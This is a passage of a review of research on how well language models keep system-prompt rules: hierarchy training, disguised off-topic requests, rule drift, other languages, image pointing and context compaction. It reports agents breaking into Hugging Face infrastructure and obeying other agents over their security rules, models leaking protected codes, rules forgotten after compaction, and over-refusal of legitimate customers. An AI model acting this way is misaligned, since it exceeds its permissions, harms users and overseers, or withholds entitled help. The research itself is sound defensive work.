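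The 239 handwritten cases contain no technical tricks. In one, the system prompt tells an assistant to draft sales emails and stay on that subject. The user, who can't work out how to cancel a television subscription, asks for an email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. GPT-4o's reply explained the assistant's purpose and included a question about the user's product, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the requested email. About half of these cases also include a list of banned words, which made them considerably harder.

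Another 504 cases try to distract the model with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation. Examples spread over several turns of conversation distracted models more than the same examples in one message, and the multi-turn version became more distracting as the number of examples grew. After 20 replies in which the assistant translated sentences, the conversation is strong evidence that the next reply should also be a translation, and only the system prompt indicates otherwise.

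GPT-4o marked the replies using criteria written for each prompt, and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134.

For training, Mu and colleagues used 1,850 other system prompts from the same libraries. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify each prompt's rules and write about five user messages that broke them and five that did not, which produced 18,497 messages in total. They first trained the model to imitate GPT-4o's replies to these messages. In a second stage, called direct preference optimization (DPO), they paired 9,968 of the replies with worse ones from a weaker model and adjusted the weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

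Training the model to imitate the realistic examples worked modestly better than training it on generic ones. Adding DPO improved results on some benchmarks by a large margin, probably because the model saw examples of breaking a rule as well as following it. After both stages, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark, although OpenAI had given GPT-4o mini its own hierarchy training. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9% after imitation and to zero after DPO. The model also completed slightly more of its users' tasks than before training, so the attacks weren't failing just because it had become less capable.

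Mu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the system prompt without changing the weights. In classifier-free guidance, software computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the system prompt (p_s) and once without it (p₀). It then chooses from the adjusted scores

log p₀(w) + γ[log p_s(w) − log p₀(w)],

where w is a token. With γ = 1 this gives the model's normal output. A higher γ exaggerates whatever difference the system prompt makes, and a cutoff excludes tokens that the model considers implausible. The method helped the original Llama 3.1 8B on most benchmarks but did little for the version with DPO training. The researchers suggest that it amplifies a mechanism for following system prompts that the model already has. If so, it can't supply one that training failed to create, and DPO may already have captured most of the benefit.

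### From formatting rules to safety rules

No developer can train a model on every rule a system prompt might contain, so it matters whether obedience carries over from one kind of rule to another. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* by training models without any safety examples. They are a different team from the Zheng and colleagues who mapped hidden states.

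The VerIH training set has 7,192 examples in which the system prompt sets a checkable requirement for format, length or keywords. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with that requirement. For instance, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages, but the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. The model being trained received a short reminder to think about how the two messages relate before answering, and it earned a reward when a code check showed that its answer met the system prompt's requirement.

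For the safety test, the researchers replaced the formatting demand with a safety prompt against offensive language, dangerous advice and copyright infringement. They used disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, from a public collection called WildJailbreak. The table compares models given the safety prompt and the reminder with the same models after training. The d′ and c values come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published percentages and counting every failed attack as a refusal.

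| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73% → 55% | 1.6% → 2.0% | 1.5 → 1.9 | 1.4 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% → 41% | 0.8% → 2.4% | 2.0 → 2.2 | 1.4 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 32% | 1.6% → 3.6% | 2.2 → 2.3 | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38% → 24% | 1.2% → 3.6% | 2.6 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88% → 71% | 1.6% → 4.0% | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.7 → 1.2 |

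Training on formatting disputes made all five models safer, so they had learned something more general than formatting. But mostly they became more willing to refuse. Their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) improved clearly only in the smallest Qwen model, although the d′ estimates are rough because the models refused so few harmless requests. The training seems to have made the models more inclined to follow the safety prompt without making them much better at recognising what it forbids. They still answered between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the harmful requests.

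Two further experiments on Qwen3-8B help explain the transfer. Training without the conflicting examples left the model answering 58% of the harmful requests instead of 41%. When trained on the conflicting examples without step-by-step reasoning, it answered only 28%, but it also refused 22% of harmless requests. Reasoning seems to have kept the model from learning to refuse indiscriminately.

Before training, the safety prompt made Qwen3.6-35B, the newest model, less safe. With reasoning switched on, the model answered 30% of the harmful requests without the prompt and 37% with it. This may be because the prompt ends by telling the model that it is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant. Training lowered the rate with the prompt to 24%, which is 6 points below the rate with no safety prompt. This improvement is much smaller than it appears in the table.

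The same model also needed less training to respect the hierarchy. On conflicts from IHEval, a benchmark that covers formatting, security and tool use, the reminder alone raised its score from 71% to 91%, and training added only 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the reminder raised the score from 35% to 46%, and training took it to 63%. Wallace and colleagues found that explaining the hierarchy in a prompt works much worse than training, but this may no longer hold for strong reasoning models, at least when nobody is designing attacks against them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the tool-use part of IHEval supplies the tool calls in advance, so it doesn't test what a model would do when choosing its own.

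Guo and colleagues found a similar transfer in GPT-5 Mini. Their training exercises excluded jailbreaks because code can't grade them reliably. Yet with a safety policy in the system prompt, the model behaved unsafely in 6.6% of test conversations before training and 0.7% after, while remaining about as helpful.

These safety tests all concern subjects that safety training already covers, so a model that gives its system prompt more weight can draw on what it knows about bombs or harassment. RealGuardrails is better evidence for rules that only the system prompt supplies. GPT-5 Mini's score there rose from 82% to 89% on the handwritten cases and from 88% to 95% on the distractors, but the model still failed one handwritten case in nine, even though those cases involve no specialised attack.

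### Conflicts missing from the training data

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation because they believed it might hold information useful for their tasks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. A ranking of system, developer, user and tool does not make clear where another agent's message belongs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published recipe had gone beyond three or four levels, and proposes one with five.

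Chen and colleagues looked for kinds of conflict that training doesn't cover. They divided tasks into goals and constraints. In "summarize this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the three bullets are a constraint. The training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

To fill the gap, the researchers generated 9,544 unusual exercises. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response is to wrap the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out. Code can produce both the right and the wrong answer, so no human or AI has to judge the responses.

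They then measured conflict resistance, which is a model's score when instructions conflict divided by its score on the same tasks without a conflict. Across four benchmarks, the training raised it by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The benchmarks covered several languages, tool use and access control, none of which resembles swapping letter cases. Before training, for example, Qwen answered a biology question in a French text it was supposed to translate into Korean, but after training it translated the question.

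Adding the new exercises to part of NVIDIA's training set also beat using that part alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. This is weaker evidence that the new type of conflict matters, because the combined set was about two and a half times as large and some of the gain may come from the extra data. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their models. In a few cases, they found resistance above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. They regard this as a sign of overdefensiveness and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.

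Together with VerIH, these results suggest that training can carry over to tasks that look nothing like the exercises. But the exercises all contain a conflict that is visible in the text. They can teach a model to put a ban on outside email above a user's demand without teaching it that a calendar invitation is a kind of email.

### Failures after the model has understood the rule

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used the written reasoning of three recent models to find where obedience fails. A model may overlook a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or decide correctly and then write a reply that contradicts its decision. The written reasoning can show that a model mentioned a rule before breaking it, though it is not a complete record of what the model computes.

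On safety conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly by ranking the instructions wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less often and mostly after ranking them correctly. In one case, a system prompt forbade the model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for the system prompt's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the requirement that the reply not contain the code, but the pseudocode it then wrote contained it. More of the usual hierarchy training might not fix this, because the model had already ranked the instructions correctly.

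The models broke formatting rules more often, and increasingly overlooked them, as the researchers inserted more harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. They could often still find the rules when asked. When the system prompt required English and the user asked for French, Gemma 4 31B obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet it almost always answered correctly when asked whether the request conflicted with the system prompt or whether a finished reply had broken the rule.

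Kariyappa and Suh turned this into a safeguard by having models check for conflicts in a separate step, either alongside the main reply or after drafting it. The better of the two methods reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Mu and colleagues had tried something similar with Llama 3 in 2025, with mixed results, so newer models probably have an ability that older ones lacked.

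### Learning a rule or its familiar wording

A model that has learned a rule should apply it however somebody phrases the situation. The Aithos Foundation tested this in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, where "safety prompt" means a published test scenario rather than part of a system prompt. The scenario it used, first released in November 2023, puts a model under pressure to trade shares on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, in four groups of 50: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. It gave every version to each model 100 times.

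Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Llama 2 made it more often as the scenario got longer, and the original wording made no special difference. Qwen 3 almost never traded in the much shorter versions of the scenario and seldom in the much longer ones, but it did in about 31% of runs with the original. Llama 3.3 also rarely traded in the much shorter versions, but it did in more than 85% of runs with the original.

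Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 learned the general rule but failed to apply it to a scenario that had probably entered their training data. This is possible, since they could have learned to imitate a published transcript of a model making the trade. But Qwen 3 did about as badly on new wordings of similar length, which it can't have memorised. Claude Haiku 3 and some other older models also did worst near the original length, and Aithos acknowledges that Haiku 3 should not have seen the scenario. Versions of that length may simply apply the pressure most effectively, while much shorter ones may lose some of it.

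The experiment shows that one wording is a poor test of whether a model has learned a rule. Anyone who tested Llama 3.3 only with a much shorter version would have thought it safe. To separate the effects of memory and pressure, Aithos would need new scenarios of the same length and intensity that no model could have seen in training.

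## Safety prompts on unfamiliar subjects, languages and tools

Models with safety prompts often receive unfamiliar inputs even when nobody is attacking them. A customer may ask a booking assistant about fractions, write to it in Swahili or send it a photograph. To measure how much of a prompt's effect remains on such inputs, researchers would ideally test familiar and unfamiliar inputs both with and without the prompt, but few studies do. Most keep the prompt and change only the input, so their results can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of safety training.

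### Requests outside the assistant's job

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *OffTopicEval* by using harmless questions. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments. Each prompt describes the assistant's job, lists what it may and may not do, and supplies a standard reply for requests outside that job. The off-topic requests were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Safety training gives a model no reason to refuse a question about fractions, so almost any refusal must come from the system prompt.

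A Llama model then rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job. A request to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The Llama model fitted these requests to the assistant's job, not to the refusals of the model under test. Lei and colleagues call them "adaptive", but they are not adaptive attacks in the usual sense. Each assistant also received 50 questions that it should answer.

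| Model | On-topic requests answered | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 95% | 84% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% |
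| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% |

On average, the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison refused 70% of plain requests and 26% of disguised ones. These models are no longer current, but their differences are still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused disguised requests almost as often as plain ones, so the weakness is not inherent in system prompts.

The rule was in the context every time, yet Llama-3.1 8B answered three quarters of the undisguised questions. An exam question about anatomy is clearly not an appointment booking, so the model probably identified the subject but gave the rule too little weight. Disguising a question also makes its subject harder to identify, because a question about a "transaction" looks like banking.

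Lei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models more likely to accept off-topic requests, but their results don't support this for every model. Qwen-3 8B, which can switch reasoning on and off, refused 46% of the disguised requests with reasoning off and 6% with it on. Qwen-3 30B comes in separate reasoning and ordinary versions, and there the reasoning version refused more, 93% compared with 24%. The way a model is trained to reason may affect its refusals more than the reasoning itself does.

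The researchers also cut each system prompt into eight sections and added them back one at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic requests with the first section alone, 33% with four, 73% with five, 85% with six and 71% with all eight. They describe this as an effect of length, but the sections also differ in content. The jump at the fifth section suggests that its content mattered, and the drop between six sections and eight suggests that a longer prompt doesn't always lead to more refusals.

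### Why a reminder helps when the rule was there all along

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two instructions after the user's request, neither of which repeated the rules. The first reminded the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" before responding. The second told the model to rewrite the request in its shortest form and then respond to it.

They scored the results with the harmonic mean 2AR/(A + R), where A is the share of on-topic requests answered and R is the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic requests. The reminder raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95.

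They argue that an off-topic request weakens the model's adherence to the system prompt because the request comes immediately before the reply. The reminder directs the model back to the system prompt's rules just as it starts to respond. It also prompts the model to compare the request with the rules, which the model may not do otherwise. Similarly, Kariyappa and Suh found that models broke a formatting rule but correctly reported the conflict in a separate check.

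Rewriting the request to remove the disguise raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised requests from 4% to 37%, compared with 85% for the reminder. So the disguise was probably only part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model that disregards "the above text" may disregard the disguise too.

The table shows the effect of the reminder. The d′ values come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published percentages, with disguised off-topic requests in place of harmful ones and on-topic requests in place of harmless ones.

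| Model | On-topic requests answered | Disguised requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 98% | 4% → 85% | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85% → 86% | 24% → 97% | 0.3 → 2.9 |
| Phi-4 | 95% → 84% | 28% → 80% | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99% → 98% | 63% → 73% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% → 57% | 37% → 94% | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% → 37% | 18% → 69% | −0.3 → 0.2 |

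The reminder made Llama-3.3 and Qwen-3 much better at distinguishing on-topic from off-topic requests. This is an exception to Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly move the refusal criterion. These models could apparently already distinguish the requests but weren't using that ability. In GPT-5 and Gemini Flash-Lite, the reminder mostly increased refusals, and Flash-Lite refused to help 43% of the customers it was supposed to serve.

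The reminder's effect also depended on the language of the request. With it, Mistral Small answered a slightly larger share of on-topic questions in English, but the share fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A developer who adds such a reminder should test it on legitimate requests in every language the product supports.

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on a small set of 2,000 on-topic and off-topic examples, but its refusal rate for plain off-topic requests fell from 60% to 3%.

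### Requests in another language

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages. An English system prompt told the models to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before using the tool. Each of 296 harmful requests included the URL of a page that would help carry it out. The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and an average of 67.4% in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

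Four commercial models fetched about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. Their d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination between the two kinds of request, fell from about 2 to about 1. A stricter system prompt would not obviously fix this, because the models had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more willing to fetch pages.

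Small models seem to fail because they don't understand the request well enough to recognise that the rule applies. When the researchers asked models to summarise the harmful goal in English, the four smallest succeeded for 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The larger models succeeded for 60% to 95% of the requests in those four languages, so they probably understood many of the harmful requests for which they fetched a page but still didn't act on the rule.

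The effect also depended on the model and the language. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of harmful requests in English, 24% in Chinese and 77% in Igbo. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose only from 34% in English to 36% in Igbo.

When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and the tool's description into the user's language, the four commercial models fetched pages for a further 5.8% to 12.1% of harmful requests. But *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports that English system prompts lead to slightly less accurate answers than prompts in the language of the question. A company that translates its whole prompt to give customers better answers could therefore weaken its safety instructions.

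Even an instruction that doesn't mention safety can have this effect. In another test, the request was in English, the page was in a different language, and the system prompt told the models which of the two to answer in. When the four commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, their share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly because of Chinese and Hindi.

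A model that fails to help with a harmless request in another language may be writing nonsense rather than refusing. When the small models were given the same instruction and harmless requests in Chinese and Hindi, an automated audit classified only 40% of their answers as refusals. About half were complaints about the language or unusable replies.

These comparisons change the language but keep the safety sentence, so they don't show how much protection the sentence provided. Part of the loss probably comes from safety training being less effective in other languages, since *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English.

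In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) gave 13 models a rule in one of six languages and a contradictory instruction from a lower-ranking source, in the same language or another. They divided each model's score with the contradiction by its score without it. Models kept an average of 52% of their performance when the system prompt gave the rule in English and the user contradicted it in Hindi, and 41% when the rule was in Hindi and the contradiction was in English.

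English rules worked best in several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% of its performance with English rules and between 56% and 60% with rules in the other languages. But Qwen3-30B obeyed Chinese rules best, and Hindi rules worked best on a test where the model had to withhold the words "Access Granted" from anyone without the right code. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model gives extra weight to the language it knows best, whoever is using it. This strengthens the rules when the developer writes in that language and weakens them when the user does.

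Twelve of the 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when it was in a different language from the lower-ranking one, and the average gain was 3 points. The difference in language may help a model tell the sources of the two instructions apart. GPT-5 kept at least 96% of its performance whatever the language of the rule.

*OffTopicEval* also reports a somewhat reassuring result, that the average refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 26% in English to 34% in Chinese and 44% in Hindi. Some of this increase was over-refusal, because the models also turned away 20% of on-topic requests in Hindi, compared with 12% in English. The disguises may also have become less convincing in translation.

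### Pointing at a picture instead of answering in words

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal experiment. The researchers tested models that accept images and can answer either in words or by pointing, that is, by returning the coordinates of a spot or a box. A robot or a program can act on those coordinates directly. The researchers wrote pairs of harmful requests that had the same image and intent and differed only in the form of the answer. One request, for example, was about which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure a person nearby.

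They ran each pair with no system prompt and with a short one prohibiting help with requests that have a dangerous or unethical intent. The table shows the refusal rates for 164 requests adapted from a robot-safety benchmark.

| Model | Refused when answering in words, without → with prompt | Refused when pointing, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% → 89.6% | 39.6% → 65.9% |
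| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.4% → 58.5% | 3.7% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.7% → 97.0% | 4.9% → 8.5% |
| VisionReasoner 7B | 20.1% → 57.3% | 3.0% → 4.3% |

The same sentence raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by 51 points when the model answered in words, but by less than 4 points when it answered by pointing. The rule was in the context and nothing contradicted it. The model's refusals in words show that it could recognise the harm. It therefore most likely failed to meet the last of the four conditions, acting on what it had recognised.

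VisionReasoner provides more direct evidence of this because it writes out its reasoning before it points. In a test about social stereotypes without a safety prompt, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the requests, but it still pointed at somebody in more than 99% of cases.

Shayegani and colleagues tested whether the models had complied because a list of coordinates leaves no room for a refusal. They changed the prompt to let the models refuse by returning dummy coordinates, but Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for pointing rose only to 11.0%. On a separate set of harmless requests, the changed prompt raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from zero to 43.7% when it answered in words, but the model refused only 2.3% when it pointed. A developer who tested this prompt only in words would think it far too strict, although it barely worked for pointing.

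The researchers attribute the gap to safety training that teaches models to refuse in text. A prompt can close part of it. The short prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals by 26 points when it was pointing, but the model still complied with about a third of the harmful requests.

Safety prompts can also distort a model's answers about harmless pictures. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) gives examples from Phi-3-vision, a 2024 model. With an ordinary prompt, the model said a bench was brown and a picture contained an umbrella. With a safety prompt, it declined to help with the bench and said the umbrella was not visible. The umbrella reply is worse than a refusal because the user cannot tell that the safety prompt caused it.

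Images can change how readily a model refuses, even without a safety prompt. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that attaching a blank picture clearly shifted the refusal criterion in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. A safety prompt tuned on text alone may therefore be too strict or too lenient when users attach photos. None of these experiments used speech.

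### Tools, and what strong models already know

Agents can also meet tools that behave unexpectedly. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, the researchers altered a tool's response. For example, a list of a customer's five orders might omit two. An agent passes only if it makes the right tool calls and gives an accurate answer, so the score measures whether it does its job correctly rather than how much harm it avoids.

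On this benchmark, safety instructions helped DeepSeek-V3.2 but barely changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro. External checks helped every model more than the instructions did. Naik and colleagues did not test their explanation that strong models have already absorbed the instructions.

Another possible explanation is that the instructions barely addressed the strong models' mistakes. Between 46% and 57% of the failures of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 Pro involved a missing tool call, as when an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. General safety advice doesn't specify which call is missing. DeepSeek chose the wrong tool more often, and the researchers think the guidance on tool use addressed this weakness directly.

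The external checks were also much better suited to the test. Before each tool call, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked for faulty arguments, missing calls and unnecessary ones, and the agent got up to two chances to correct itself. The agents therefore had this help as well as a reminder of the rules. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the test. Still, in one set of runs with Claude Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of 151 failures and spoiled only 2 of 429 successes, so they did not work by blocking everything.

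The pointing experiment is better evidence that strong models gain little from instructions they already learned to follow in training. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in words, a general one-sentence safety prompt raised its score by 3.6 points. It already refused 86% of the harmful requests, so it had little room to improve. The same prompt added 26.3 points when the model answered by pointing, a less familiar task where its trained refusals were much weaker. A developer who connects a model to a new tool therefore shouldn't drop the safety prompt just because it added little in ordinary chat.

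## Long sessions and summarised histories

A rule can lose its effect during a long session in two ways. It may stay in the context but affect the replies less as other text builds up around it, or the agent's software may delete it when shortening the history to save space. A reminder or better training may help if the model can still read the rule, but a deleted rule has to be put back into the context.

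### Rules that fade while still in the context

Researchers call the gradual loss of obedience over a conversation instruction drift. The usual explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Whenever the model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ,

where t is the number of tokens so far, s is the number in the system prompt and αᵢ is the weight on the i-th token. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would be s/t. A 300-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a conversation of 3,000 tokens and 1% in one of 30,000.

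Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested this idea on models that are now obsolete. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction to reply in French. At each round, the researchers asked one of them a test question to check whether it still followed its own prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its prompt within eight rounds. It even began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only pick up from the partner's replies.

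In a smaller Llama model, the system prompt's share of attention did fall, but it didn't follow the curve s/t. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped when the next turn began. Li and colleagues offer attention decay only as a hypothesis, because they had only seen it occur alongside drift. They then tried split-softmax, which raises the share π to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. This reduced drift, as did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, though stronger versions of either method lowered the model's score on a knowledge test. The improvement is consistent with the hypothesis, but extra attention to an instruction might reduce drift even if something else caused it.

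*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that supports the attention account. It also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information a token contributes, because some tokens attract a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. A model can also disobey a rule that it can still read and apply when asked, as Gemma 4 31B did in Kariyappa and Suh's tests.

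### Prohibitions and requirements

Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a software fault to investigate and eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Nobody asked the models to break any of the rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and code checked whether the report followed the rules.

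Gamage published results for individual rules in four models. The table shows how often the models' reports followed three of these rules at turns 5, 16 and 25, in runs without extra material.

| Model | No bullet points | Include the incident number | End with a set tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 33% → 20% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 27% → 10% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 47% → 40% → 33% |
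| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 60% → 63% | 37% → 97% → 100% | 43% → 80% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is broader than these results support. Most of the decay was in the rule against bullet points. Mistral also began to break the rule against code blocks, but the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" mostly held. Qwen often left out the required tag from the start. Bullet points are a natural choice for a long technical report, so the rules that fade may be those that oppose a strong habit. A required phrase also has an advantage, as Gamage acknowledges, because every reply that contains it is an example for the next one.

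The number of tokens, not turns, predicted failures, but the kind of text also mattered. In some runs, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, and most models broke more rules. Neutral descriptions of at least the same length accounted for only 38% of this increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The system prompt's share of the text can't explain that difference by itself.

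Gamage argues that bans on disclosing passwords or forwarding data should decay in the same way, but did not test any. The models also read the eight rules in a file at the second turn, not in the system prompt, so the rules may have carried less authority from the beginning. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, which would be about every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. None of the experiment's three conditions tested this remedy, and 50% is far too low a threshold for a rule that protects passwords.

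Gemma scored perfectly here, where the history was long but no user asked for anything the system prompt ruled out. This is consistent with its failures in Kariyappa and Suh's tests, where the history ended with such a request.

### Users who keep asking

Safety training can also fail over a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B, with one request for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. An automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply.

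The models gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time. By the sixth reply, the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. On average, about 70% of the decline came within the first six replies, when the conversations were still fairly short.

Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline. The user's demands and the model's earlier concessions accumulated as the conversations grew, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In one analysis, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe over time, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history mattered as well as the latest message, although a harmless-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful goal. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) uses the term "attention pollution" for earlier errors or distracting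 content that interfere with later responses, and distinguishes it from useful text merely being outnumbered by other text.

The simulated user pursued the goal persistently, whereas an attacker who splits up a task tries to hide the goal. The researchers also used only two starting requests and did not vary the safety prompt, so their figures are of little use for estimating how much protection a prompt would add.

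### Rules that the software deletes

Agents can work for hours and fill their context with files and the results of tool calls. When the context is nearly full, the software replaces the older history with a summary, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents have a language model write the summary. After compaction, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

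What survives depends partly on the summariser's instructions. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's instruction, which mentions constraints and user preferences. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) includes an Anthropic instruction that asks for anything helpful, including the state of the work, next steps and learnings, but doesn't mention rules.

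In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what happens when a summary omits a rule. Each test session began with a rule, continued with a long series of harmless tasks, and ended with a request that would break the rule if carried out. The request included everything the agent needed, so missing information could not explain a failure to carry it out. Code then checked the agent's tool call for violations, such as an email address outside the company. Seven models performed nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

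With the rule in the full history, no model broke it, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Without any rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's benefit. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. In a larger run with five of the models, the rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points.

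The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule.

| What the rule prohibited | Increase in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Emailing in a language other than English | 67 |
| Emailing outside the company | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploying outside an approved region | 33 |
| Deleting data from a live database | 14 |
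| Reading a private access key | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Turning off audit logs | 0 |

Violations rose by an average of 50 points for the five company-specific rules and 6 points for the four safety norms. Safety training still covers the norms when their text is lost, but it doesn't cover the company's own rules. A developer who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

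### Why the summary matters

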